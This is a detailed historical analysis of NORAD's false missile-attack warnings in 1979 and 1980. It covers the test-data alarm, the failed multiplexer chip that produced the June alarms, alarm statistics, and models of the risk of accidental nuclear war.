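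Some officials later sounded more certain that improper test procedures were involved. In a June 1980 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that the new alarms, unlike the one in November, could not be traced to such procedures. GAO told Congress in 1985 that "lax test procedures" had been one of the problems behind the false warnings.

These statements may be consistent with Hartinger's. NORAD had connected a test computer to the live system, apparently without adequately warning everyone who might see the results. That was a procedural mistake, however the data crossed between them. It explains why a test could cause an alarm, but not which switch, command or fault let the data through on 9 November.

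Hartinger assured Allen that NORAD had established "stringent safeguards" against a repeat. He added that major work remained, including a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain so that NORAD could finish 427M without affecting the live system.

The safeguards had already been tested twice that month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a trial on 5 March, with a NORAD general present, of a new Pave Paws radar on the West Coast that was not yet in service. The first two simulations went correctly, but during the third the radar's computer identified a simulated target as real and sent the information to NORAD. NORAD convened a missile display conference at 1945 Greenwich Mean Time (12:45 p.m. in Colorado), and the staff immediately recognised the error.

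The next day NORAD tested 427M with data from a warning satellite. The organisers had notified all participants 72 hours in advance, switched on lights that marked the data as a test and opened a telephone line between the command posts. At noon Colorado time, staff at a data centre told staff at a ground station in Australia to throw a switch. The switch ended up in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real.

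Officials disagreed about whose mistake this was. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia for setting the switch incorrectly. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had caused the station to receive the wrong order. Because of the precautions, everyone knew at once that the data came from a test, and no military forces reacted on either day.

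The new procedures had prevented another alert but had not kept simulated data out of the live warning system. On 7 March Perry asked Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, to go to NORAD and recommend further corrections. Hartinger sent Allen his assurance about the safeguards a week later.

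## How did one failed chip cause the alarms of May and June 1980?

The safeguards that Hartinger described in March 1980 dealt with test data, but the next false alarms had a different source. On 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, screens at SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie showed missiles that no satellite or radar had detected. Brown later told Carter that NORAD's main computer had not indicated an attack either. The false numbers came from a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts, and investigators eventually blamed one of its chips.

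SAC's bomber crews started their engines on both June dates. On 3 June an airborne command post also took off in the Pacific, although NORAD had already judged the warning false.

### How zeros became twos

NORAD's computers analysed the sensor data and sent the results to screens in Cheyenne Mountain. A communications multiplexer put the results into message form and sent them to the other command posts: SAC, the NMCC, the ANMCC and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. Hart and Goldwater point out that the multiplexer took no part in the analysis.

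The multiplexer was a small computer. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown told Carter on 7 June that each channel of the NORAD computer system had a multiplexer, and that the faulty one served channel B, which was then in operation. Borning (1987) identifies it as a Data General machine. This is consistent with the GAO report, which lists Data General as the 427M contractor that supplied the system's interface processors.

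Most of the time NORAD had no missiles to report, so the multiplexer sent the filler message. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs. As long as the line worked, the other command posts received steady reports of no missiles, but a change to any of the zeros would turn the message into a report of an attack.

Computers store a decimal digit as a group of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. In the usual four-bit code, the positions have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the digit is the sum of the values of the positions that contain a 1.

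| Digit | Four-bit code | Bits that differ from the code for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | None |
| 2 | 0010 | One |
| 6 | 0110 | Two |
| 9 | 1001 | Two |

Changing a single bit therefore turns a zero into a two. The published reports do not say which code the multiplexer used, but ASCII and EBCDIC, the two main character codes of the period, both end their digits with these four bits.

The suspect chip was a 74175, a common type that holds four bits. At each clock pulse, it copies the bits at its inputs to its outputs and keeps them there until the next pulse. If the output for the bit worth 2 wrongly gave a 1, the chip would turn a zero into a two.

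One such error turns 000 into 002, 020 or 200, depending on which digit it affects. The National Security Archive uses this to explain why SAC's screen first showed two SLBMs and then 200. The fault must have been intermittent, because a bit stuck permanently at 1 would have turned 000 into 222. Hart and Goldwater write that the twos appeared at random command posts and in random parts of the message.

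The Department of Defense memorandum records ten false counts over the three days. Eight contain only zeros and twos, such as 200, 220 and 2,020. The other two are 9,000 on 28 May and 6 on 6 June. Turning a zero into a six requires the "4" and "2" bits to change, while a nine requires the "8" and "1" bits to change. The chip could have produced both counts only if each of its four bits went wrong at some point.

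That is possible if the whole chip was failing. Someone could also have misread the 9,000, which was visible for only a few seconds. Or a screen that added up several parts of the message could have shown 6 if three of them each contained a 2. These explanations are guesses. Brown and the senators say the fault produced twos, and neither account mentions the discrepancy.

### Why error checking did not catch the change

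Adding a parity bit is a simple way to detect a changed bit. The sender chooses this extra bit so that the total number of 1s is even, and the receiver rejects any message with an odd number. This would detect a zero that had become a two, but only if the sender added the parity bit before the change.

| When the sender adds the parity bit | What arrives (digit, then parity bit) | Number of 1s | Result |
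|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chip changes 0 to 2 | 0010, 0 | One | The receiver detects an error |
| After the chip changes 0 to 2 | 0010, 1 | Two | The receiver accepts the digit |

If the equipment calculated the parity bit after the fault had changed a digit, the bit would match the wrong digit. Stronger methods have the same limitation. In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the results. This can detect many kinds of damage on the line, but not an error already in the message when the sender did the division.

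To catch the twos, NORAD needed to calculate a check before the data reached the faulty chip, or to compare the finished message with the original result. GAO blamed "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". Hart and Goldwater list parity and cyclic redundancy checks among the improvements NORAD made afterwards, which they call an extension of its end-to-end checking. So the lines may already have had some protection, but the senators do not describe it.

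The filler message made the fault more serious because it had places for missile numbers, where a stray 2 would be read as a number of missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon attributed the June alarms to "faulty message design" as well as to the chip. In a test message without those places, the same fault would probably have produced a garbled line check. NORAD later adopted such a format.

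### Why NORAD's own screens stayed clear

Unlike in November 1979, NORAD's staff saw nothing unusual, because the computers' results reached their screens without passing through the multiplexer. NORAD also had no screen showing what it was sending to the other posts.

When SAC telephoned about incoming missiles, NORAD's staff could correctly say that they had no sign of any, but they could not see that their own equipment was sending the warning.

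SAC also had no direct BMEWS data to compare with NORAD's messages. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, SAC's screen showed false BMEWS counts in all three alarms.

### What happened on 28 May?

During the alarm on 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the ANMCC's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Screens at NORAD and the NMCC showed no missiles, according to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a talking paper that a NORAD captain prepared that July. SAC took no action, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

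Budura described the May alarm as a smaller version of the one on 3 June. The public did not know about it until the National Security Archive published evidence of it in 2012. NORAD had six days between the two alarms to find the fault, but was still using the same computer configuration when the false counts returned.

### What happened on 3 June?

This timeline counts from the first false SLBMs on SAC's screen.

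| Minutes | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 before | The NMCC's screen showed missiles that posed no threat | Budura |
| 0 | SAC's screen showed two SLBMs, then more 18 seconds later | Hart and Goldwater |
| 2 | SAC sounded the alert for its crews | Budura |
| Soon after | SAC's screen cleared, NORAD reported no detections, and SAC told the crews to stop their engines but stay aboard | Hart and Goldwater |
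| 6 | SAC's screen began to show 2,020 ICBMs | Department of Defense |
| 12 | The NMCC's screen began to show 200 SLBMs | Department of Defense |
| 14 | The NMCC convened a missile display conference | Budura |
| About 15 | NORAD assessed the information as false | Budura |
| 24 | The NMCC convened a threat assessment conference | Budura |
| 26 | Pacific Command launched its airborne command post | Budura |
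| 28 to 29 | Atlantic Command mistakenly reported SLBMs, and NORAD again reported no attack | Budura |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended | Department of Defense |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert | Department of Defense |

The sources agree more closely on these intervals than on the time of day. Hart and Goldwater put the first false SLBMs at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time, while Budura gives 0525. If Budura used Greenwich Mean Time, as military logs usually do, that would be 1:25 a.m. in Washington, about an hour earlier than the senators' time. But he and Brown both say the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

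**SAC's response.** SAC staff telephoned NORAD about the display and learned that NORAD had no indication of any launch. The duty controller still sent the crews to their aircraft, as his standing instruction required. They included bomber and tanker crews and the crews of SAC's own command aircraft, according to a Defense Department fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980). SAC's commander then ordered the crews to shut down their engines but remain on board.

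Brown's memorandum of 7 June leaves out the order to stop the engines, so a reader could easily assume that the engines ran for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater say the order came shortly after SAC's screen first cleared. The New York Times also reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had received word of the warning. The National Security Archive notes that neither detail appears in the Pentagon's account.

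Soon after the alarm began, NORAD told the other posts that there was no attack. It repeated this about a minute into the missile display conference and again near the end. Meanwhile, the multiplexer kept sending false counts. By the time the NMCC's screen showed 200 SLBMs, SAC's had already shown SLBMs, then nothing, then ICBMs.

During the missile display conference, another 220 ICBMs appeared, all of which had supposedly landed already. According to Hart and Goldwater, everyone was convinced by then that the data were wrong, and the conference continued because the command posts were trying to find the source.

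The NMCC's duty officer moved to a threat assessment conference about nine minutes after NORAD had called the information false, which is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater say he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, the NMCC asked NORAD for an assessment when the conference began.

Both could be true if the officer wanted a formal statement from NORAD's commander in front of all the commands. But his request may also mean that people in the Pentagon were less certain than the senators suggest. Convening the conference set off precautionary actions elsewhere.

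Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post, Blue Eagle, because a threat assessment conference had begun. Hart and Goldwater write that it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Budura puts the launch two or three minutes before NORAD's final report. Both accounts can be right if Budura was recording the launch order, because the aircraft needed seven minutes to get into the air. Either way, the launch came after NORAD's earlier assessment that the information was false. Blue Eagle stayed up for several hours.

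The President's airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base taxied into position but did not take off. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski forwarded, the senior watch officer told it to hold because the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's screens. The fact sheet gives no time for this, but if it is right about the screens, this probably happened after minute 12, when SLBMs first appeared on them.

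Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call fits the date of 3 June, but what he reportedly heard fits the timeline less well. In Robert Gates's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, Odom first told Brzezinski of about 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200, and called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD had already judged the information false by the time the threat assessment conference began at about 2:50 a.m., so it would be strange if officers on the conference were still reporting an all-out attack. Someone may have called Odom earlier, or the story may have become more dramatic before Gates published it in 1996.

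**How long the alarm lasted.** Some accounts give a much shorter duration, probably because they count only the time officers took to reject the first warning. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the Secretary of State that each of the June alarms lasted about three minutes, and Borning gives three minutes and 12 seconds for the one on 3 June. Brown says the right people recognised the June alarms as false within two or three minutes. On 3 June, it took another half hour to end every conference and alert.

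### Why did the fault return on 6 June?

After the 3 June alarm, NORAD tried both to protect the system from the fault and to reproduce it. Programmers installed what Budura calls a "software trap", which, according to Brown, was meant to recognise a repeat of the error and interrupt the false transmission. NORAD also returned all its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping, according to Hart and Goldwater, to reproduce the false data and so find the faulty equipment.

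The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time on 6 June, according to the senators' account. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds the NMCC's showed six missiles and the ANMCC's showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first count, SAC alerted its crews again and the NMCC convened a missile display conference.

This time NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended only four minutes after the first false count. But Budura records more false indications over the next ten minutes, while staff were looking for the source. SAC told its crews to shut down their engines but kept them in their aircraft, and ended the alert after 17 minutes.

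GAO lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June, probably by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that officers had kept the alarm from reaching that level and that the President's airborne command post did not move. Budura and Brown mention only a missile display conference, and Hart and Goldwater do not include 6 June in their list of threat assessment conferences.

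Brown admitted that the software trap had failed, but he did not explain why. In one part of the Department of Defense memorandum he wrote that it did not immediately identify the error, and in another that it did not prevent the error from recurring. The trap might have examined the data before they reached the faulty chip, when it would have found only zeros, or it might have checked for a pattern that the random twos did not match.

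Brown told Carter in a memorandum the next day that a similar error had occurred despite the software change, but he did not mention that NORAD had restored the configuration in which the error first appeared to try to reproduce the fault. GAO says that the second failure came "during operational testing". Borning agrees with the senators that NORAD kept the same configuration in the hope that the error would recur.

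NORAD evidently did this with the multiplexer still connected to the other command posts, since their screens showed the results. None of the accounts records whether SAC's duty controller was told in advance, as the participants in the March satellite test had been.

He did have a better way to check. After the 3 June alarm, the command posts had set up a permanently open telephone connection called Voice Tell so that staff could quickly override a false computer warning. But SAC's standing instruction to alert the crews still applied.

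After the second alarm, NORAD switched to its Mission Essential Backup Unit, a standby computer with completely different hardware and software. This took the suspect minicomputer out of use and gave all the command posts the same information, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. Brown called the arrangement an appropriate temporary measure, and NORAD was still using it in late July.

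### How certain was the diagnosis?

Soon after the 3 June alarm, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the Defense Department did not yet know what had triggered the warning shown on the display. Carter had also asked whether the two computer systems were connected. Brzezinski replied that they were, but that the connection had apparently not made both behave in the same way. He added that "the mysteries in this incident", together with earlier ones, had disturbed officials enough for William Perry to lead a much wider review.

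By 7 June investigators had traced all three alarms to the multiplexer, though Brown still described the cause as a hardware or software failure. On 11 and 12 June an outside task force under Bob Evans examined NORAD's computers, according to a memorandum from Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen to Brown. The task force considered a "suspect integrated circuit" the most likely cause, but not a certain one, according to the National Security Archive's summary. On 17 June the Pentagon announced that NORAD had reached that conclusion with high confidence. The New York Times headline the next day mentioned the chip's price, 46 cents.

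Brown wrote to Carter on 12 July that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The National Security Archive sees a conflict between the July statement and the senators' claim that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, and suggests that later attempts may have failed. The two statements may also describe different tests. On 6 June NORAD ran the whole system and got the false counts again, which supported the view that something in that configuration was faulty. The July statement concerned only the suspected circuit. Engineers therefore lacked the most direct evidence against the chip, but they could not rule it out, because an intermittent fault can easily disappear when a part is tested separately.

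Investigators looked for a physical cause of the chip's failure. Its pins had silver tarnish, which might have interfered with its electrical contacts. Hart and Goldwater list examinations by Texas Instruments, Hauser Labs, the Air Force Academy's chemical laboratories and a team from Ford Aerospace, one of the main 427M contractors. All four concluded that the tarnish had not contributed. The Ford Aerospace team identified the 74175 chip as the cause of the June alarms, but the senators' summary doesn't explain why it failed.

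Other engineers found separate problems in 427M. A check of more than 3,000 wires found wiring errors, and specialists altered the 5-volt and 12-volt power supplies in the communications segment. The standard 74175 runs on 5 volts, so an unstable supply might have made a working chip malfunction. The senators do not link the power supplies to the alarms, and by October they treated the chip as the established cause.

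The evidence that the multiplexer failed is stronger than the evidence that the chip did. The false counts appeared on screens that depended on the multiplexer but not on NORAD's screens, which received the same results by another route. A fault in one bit also explains most of the false counts, but a fault elsewhere in the multiplexer could have changed the same bit. Switching to the backup computer could not show which part had failed, because it took the whole multiplexer out of use.

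## How common were false alarms, and why were most dismissed quickly?

How common false alarms were depends on which events one counts. The false missiles of June 1980 were unusual, but they set off a routine kind of telephone call, the missile display conference. Duty officers at the four command posts held these conferences several times a day as the first stage of evaluating a warning, and almost all went no further.

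### What do the official numbers count?

Hart and Goldwater published the fullest figures.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences took place about four times a day in 1979 and twelve times a day in early 1980. Most were not false alarms in the ordinary sense, because either a sensor had detected something neither threatening nor ambiguous, or staff had moved or adjusted a sensor and expected odd readings for a while.

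The conferences on possible threats are a better measure. Officers held one about every five days in 1979 and one every two or three days in early 1980. Some probably concerned Soviet missile tests. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that there were about 50 to 60 of these tests a year, and that a few events lasted long enough, or looked odd enough, for SAC to alert its crews or start engines. SAC's response to the failed chip was therefore not unique.

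The count could rise without the system getting worse. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) gives three other reasons for the increase. More sensitive sensors had come into service, and their operators had to keep calibrating and testing them. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for convening a missile display conference.

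Equipment errors are a separate category. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. This was an estimate from memory, because nobody kept records of such errors before June 1980.

### Why did the White House count only seven?

Carter visited the NMCC in January 1978 and had questions about the warning system. Brzezinski replied in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976.

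Brzezinski was summarizing a longer answer from Brown and left out the definition of an alarm that the number depended on. In the Department of Defense's *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978), Brown counted an alarm only if a warning system's threat reports crossed one of three automatic thresholds.

| Alarm level | Meaning | Calculated rate of false alarms |
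|---|---|---|
| Three (lowest) | So many threat reports that an attack is the usual explanation | Less than one a year |
| Two | An attack is more likely | Less than one in 10 years |
| One (highest) | An attack is almost certainly the cause | Less than one in 25 years |

A single doubtful track could lead the duty officers to confer by telephone without crossing any of these thresholds, so Brown's total would not have included most of the events that led to the counted conferences.

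Brown's list included false alarms caused by the Moon in 1960, a software error in 1964, several satellites at once in 1966 and the launch of an American Polaris missile in August 1976. All four reached only level three. But a mistake by staff in March 1975 and a computer hardware fault in December 1976 each caused an alarm at level one, which was supposed to be almost certain evidence of an attack. Two level-one alarms in 18 years is more than the calculated rate, though too few to prove the calculation wrong. NORAD's commander gave a confidence assessment of "no" every time.

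Ray's official history puts the Moon alarm at level five, then the highest, while Brown put it at the bottom of a different scale. Someone may have converted the old level to the new scale, or the two documents may give different accounts of how serious the alarm looked.

Even by Brown's definition, the count of seven may be slightly too low. The coastal radars had been in service since 1970, but he said only that they had produced no false alarms in the previous five years.

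### Real objects, test data and faulty equipment

The false alarms had three main sources: real objects that the system misinterpreted, test data that it processed as real, and faults in its own equipment. Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, test data caused the one in November 1979 and a failed chip caused the one in June 1980. The other two began with sensors that were probably tracking real objects.

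On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported an SLBM off the state's coast, and the report woke Colonel Odom. Hart and Goldwater attribute it to a rocket body in a low orbit that was about to decay. Two days after the alarm, however, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski that the cause was still unknown. Investigators had found no malfunction, and further work had made a falling Soviet space object seem less likely. The radar's software was also supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles.

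Odom thought the cause might never be known. Investigators may have identified the rocket body during the following year, but the senators do not explain how, so their answer is plausible but not certain.

Odom took some comfort in the fact that the telephone system had worked well. The White House switchboard could have connected President Carter immediately. But Odom pointed out that Carter would have had only "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

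**The Kuril Islands, 15 March 1980.** The missiles in this case were real, but officers were unsure where one of them would land. The NMCC convened the conference at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March (15 March Greenwich time). SAC had changed its readiness two minutes earlier, and the President's airborne command post began to taxi as the conference opened. Five minutes later, officers had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

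Odom mentions two missiles and the senators mention four, perhaps because Odom counted only the tracks under discussion. He thought the officers could perhaps have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

Test data had caused a false alarm long before 427M existed. On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that an attack would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, a simulation tape had been playing when a satellite appeared on the instruments.

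*Falling Leaves (radar network)*, an encyclopedia article on the radars watching Cuba, separates the two events, attributing the Tampa warning to the test tape and an unidentified track over Georgia later that day to a satellite. FOX 13 News' *Today marks 53 years since the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015) mentions only a readiness test. All three accounts are short and were written long after the event, but they agree that a test was under way.

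**Pave Paws, 5 March 1980.** During a trial, the new West Coast radar reported a simulated target as real. Staff started the test tape at 1944 Greenwich Mean Time, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and NORAD convened a missile display conference one minute later. This time the staff had an easy reason to reject the report, because the radar was not yet in service.

### What gave the false warnings away?

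Most Soviet tests were easy to dismiss because the missiles were flying in harmless directions. Other warnings were dismissed because no second sensor supported them. Forden and colleagues observed that although the Defense Support Program satellites were built to report launches, their most important function by 2000 had been to assure leaders that nobody had launched anything.

Officers could also recognise a false warning by its pattern. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the 3 June 1980 data: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing significantly different things. Faulty equipment had produced random numbers, which resembled an attack much less closely than the simulated attack of November 1979 had.

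### How much is a second sensor worth?

Robert Turner examined ways of combining several warning systems in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (1969), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses. He used simple calculations of warning probabilities and false-warning rates. Such calculations can show why officers were usually right to dismiss a warning, and when the same reasoning would become dangerous.

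Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a Soviet attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, that an attack would produce one warning, and that officers evaluate 78 warnings a year, as they did in 1979. Then about 1 in 78,000 warnings would be real.

Now add an independent second sensor that is right 99 percent of the time. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and stays silent in 99 percent of false ones. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

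odds after the second report = odds before it × (chance of that report in an attack ÷ chance of that report without an attack)

If the second sensor detects no attack, the fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 1/99, and the chance that the warning is real falls to about 1 in 7.7 million. If the second sensor also detects an attack, the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, and the chance rises to about 1 in 790, so a false alarm is still by far the more likely explanation.

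That conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might be a hundred times higher:

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, normal times | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First warning alone | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 780 |
| Independent second sensor is silent | 1 in 7.7 million | 1 in 77,000 |
| Independent second sensor agrees | 1 in 790 | 1 in 9 |
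| Second sensor agrees, but one false warning in ten fools both | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 87 |
| Second display only repeats the first sensor's data | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 780 |

The example treats all 78 warnings alike, which real officers would not do. A display of more than 200 SLBMs looks much more like an attack than one doubtful track off Oregon, so the estimated probability of an attack should be higher from the start.

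In the last two rows, the sources are not independent. If one false warning in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, the second sensor agrees with about 11 percent of false warnings instead of 1 percent, and its agreement provides roughly a tenth as much evidence of an attack. An officer who believed the sensors were independent would overestimate the chance of an attack about tenfold. The last row corresponds to November 1979, when all four command posts were displaying NORAD's data.

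A sensor may also give no warning because it isn't working. If the second sensor were out of action a tenth of the time without anyone knowing, the lack of a warning from it would reduce the chance of a real attack only to about 1 in 710,000 in normal times. If officers know the sensors are working, as they did in November 1979, the chance is about eleven times smaller.

In a crisis, NORAD's rules may have made a false warning harder to dismiss. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who says NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (the general judgement of how likely an attack was), and that any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. If strategic intelligence already suggested during a crisis that an attack was likely,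 one false sensor report could have been enough to meet that standard.

In the example, a hundredfold rise in the chance of an attack has almost exactly the same effect as agreement from a second sensor. But it brings the chance to only 1 in 780, which would hardly justify high confidence. Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. In a crisis, a silent sensor might therefore have increased the alarm.

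### What have risk models made of the counts?

In the 1980s, researchers began using the conference counts to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war. Marsh describes a model by Linn Sennott and a colleague, Crissey, that counts missile display conferences called to evaluate possible threats as false alarms. In this model, retaliation follows automatically if officers take too long to resolve a false alarm.

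Wallace, Crissey and Sennott developed this approach in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). According to Barrett and colleagues, the paper estimated the chance that a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis, when a leader might be under great pressure to launch. It did not estimate how likely a crisis was.

The time available largely determines the answer. If officers resolve warnings in an average of *y* minutes, and the resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a warning outlasts a decision time of *w* minutes is:

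chance of no resolution = e^(−*w*/*y*)

Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives values based largely on the 1986 study. Its most likely average for *y* is 3.5 minutes. If American leaders were prepared to launch on evidence from one kind of sensor, its best guess for *w* is about 20 minutes for an ICBM attack but only 3.25 minutes for an SLBM attack. With these values in the formula, 0.3 percent of ICBM warnings and 40 percent of SLBM warnings would not be resolved in time.

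At the 1979 rate, officers would hold about six conferences on possible threats in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would last longer than the decision time would be about 2 percent if all of them concerned ICBMs and about 92 percent if all of them concerned SLBMs.

But even when a conference was unresolved, people still had to decide whether to fire. Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey's definition of a false alarm did not match NORAD's, and that such models left those people out. The Mount Hebo case supports her. Time ran out on 3 October 1979, and the officer in charge doubted the missile was real, partly because the predicted moment of impact was passing. In Marsh's own model, accidental war was "not very probable" if the United States waited for the stronger evidence required for launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

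Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model that covers false alarms in both the United States and Russia. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. For each simulated case, the computer picks one of the seven annual counts of missile display conferences recorded between 1977 and 1983, which range from 43 to 255. It also picks either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. It then applies estimates of how often a crisis occurs, how often an alarm reaches the national leader and how often the leader launches.

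| Assumption about leaders | Mean yearly chance of inadvertent war | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The least certain step is the launch decision, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case, a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995 that Russian leaders briefly considered a possible attack. Because that case did not lead to a launch, their statistical method gives an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These averages mostly reflect a lack of evidence, but the final result depends directly on them.

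Two of the model's other assumptions also fit the history of the alarms poorly. One is that false alarms are independent events, but a single fault caused those of 3 and 6 June 1980. The other is that a threat assessment conference normally begins after a second sensor system confirms the first. In November 1979 and June 1980 no sensor had detected a missile, and at Mount Hebo the officers were still waiting for confirmation from a second radar. The model's estimate of how often such a conference would lead to the next stage may therefore be wrong.

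Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. One trend is that risk falls when there is more time to decide. The model's median risk drops from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year when both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, also discusses the danger that the United States or Russia might mistake an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack.

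The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war is a weak test of the estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, could rule out only a yearly risk above about 8 percent. If the risk had been 2 percent a year, there would still have been a 47 percent chance of no such war in that period.

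## How close did the alarms come to a nuclear launch?

No one asked the President for a decision during any of the alarms, so a launch was always several steps away. But the alarms differed in how far up the chain of command the warning went and which forces moved.

| Alarm | Highest conference | Forces that moved | Most senior person told at the time | Minutes to a judgement of no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
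| 5 October 1960 | None recorded | None in official histories; SAC may have alerted some crews | Unknown; later accounts name NORAD's commander or his deputy | Unknown |
| 9 November 1979 | Threat assessment | Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off | Unknown, but not Carter or Brown | Under 6, or 8 |
| 3 June 1980 | Threat assessment | SAC crews started engines; Pacific airborne command post took off; the President's taxied | Unknown; possibly Brzezinski | About 15 |
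| 6 June 1980 | Missile display | SAC crews started engines | Unknown; Odom informed Brzezinski that day | Under 4 |

Wainstein and colleagues record little about the 1960 alarm except that NORAD and SAC treated it as false. The 1979 figure of under six minutes comes from the Harold Brown report that Odom forwarded, and the figure of eight minutes comes from the Air Force Historical Foundation. The 15 minutes for 3 June end with the formal assessment recorded in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications*, but NORAD had told SAC much earlier that it saw no launches. Neither Brown nor Budura lists who joined the threat assessment conferences.

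According to the Foundation, NORAD concluded after eight minutes in November 1979 that no attack was underway, and Brown's report supports the Foundation's account. A heading in the National Security Archive's 2020 collection makes the incident look far more dangerous, stating that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The heading is probably missing the word "no".

### What still had to happen before a launch

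In 1979 and 1980, a threat assessment conference would normally have led to a missile launch only after five more steps:

1. NORAD's commander judged with medium or high confidence that an attack was under way.
2. The NMCC convened a missile attack conference, which brought in the President.
3. The President decided to retaliate.
4. Officers sent his order to the missile crews.
5. The crews carried it out.

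None of the alarms completed the first step, and the one on 6 June stopped one conference earlier. SAC's engine starts were not part of this sequence. According to the Department of Defense memorandum of June 1980, no SAC aircraft taxied.

Bartholomew told the Secretary of State that NORAD's computer was only a "burglar alarm" with no direct role in decisions to retaliate. He was right about who had the authority to retaliate, but a President deciding within minutes would have had little information beyond what the warning system and its operators provided.

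A launch was probably even less likely in October 1960. While BMEWS was still in preparation, National Security Council planners doubted that American doctrine would allow a missile launch, which can't be reversed, solely because a warning system had reported an attack. Their study is in a 2019 National Security Archive collection. By November 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was telling a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the President, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. Although a rapid launch had become possible, McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office.

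### Was Brzezinski a minute away from calling the President?

The best-known story of a near-launch is Robert Gates's account of the 3 a.m. call, which the National Security Archive quotes at length. Gates, later Secretary of Defense, was repeating what Brzezinski had told him.

Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes, and said he would wait for confirmation of the launch and the targets before calling Carter. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles, which meant an all-out attack. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call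 Carter, Odom telephoned again to say other warning systems showed no launches.

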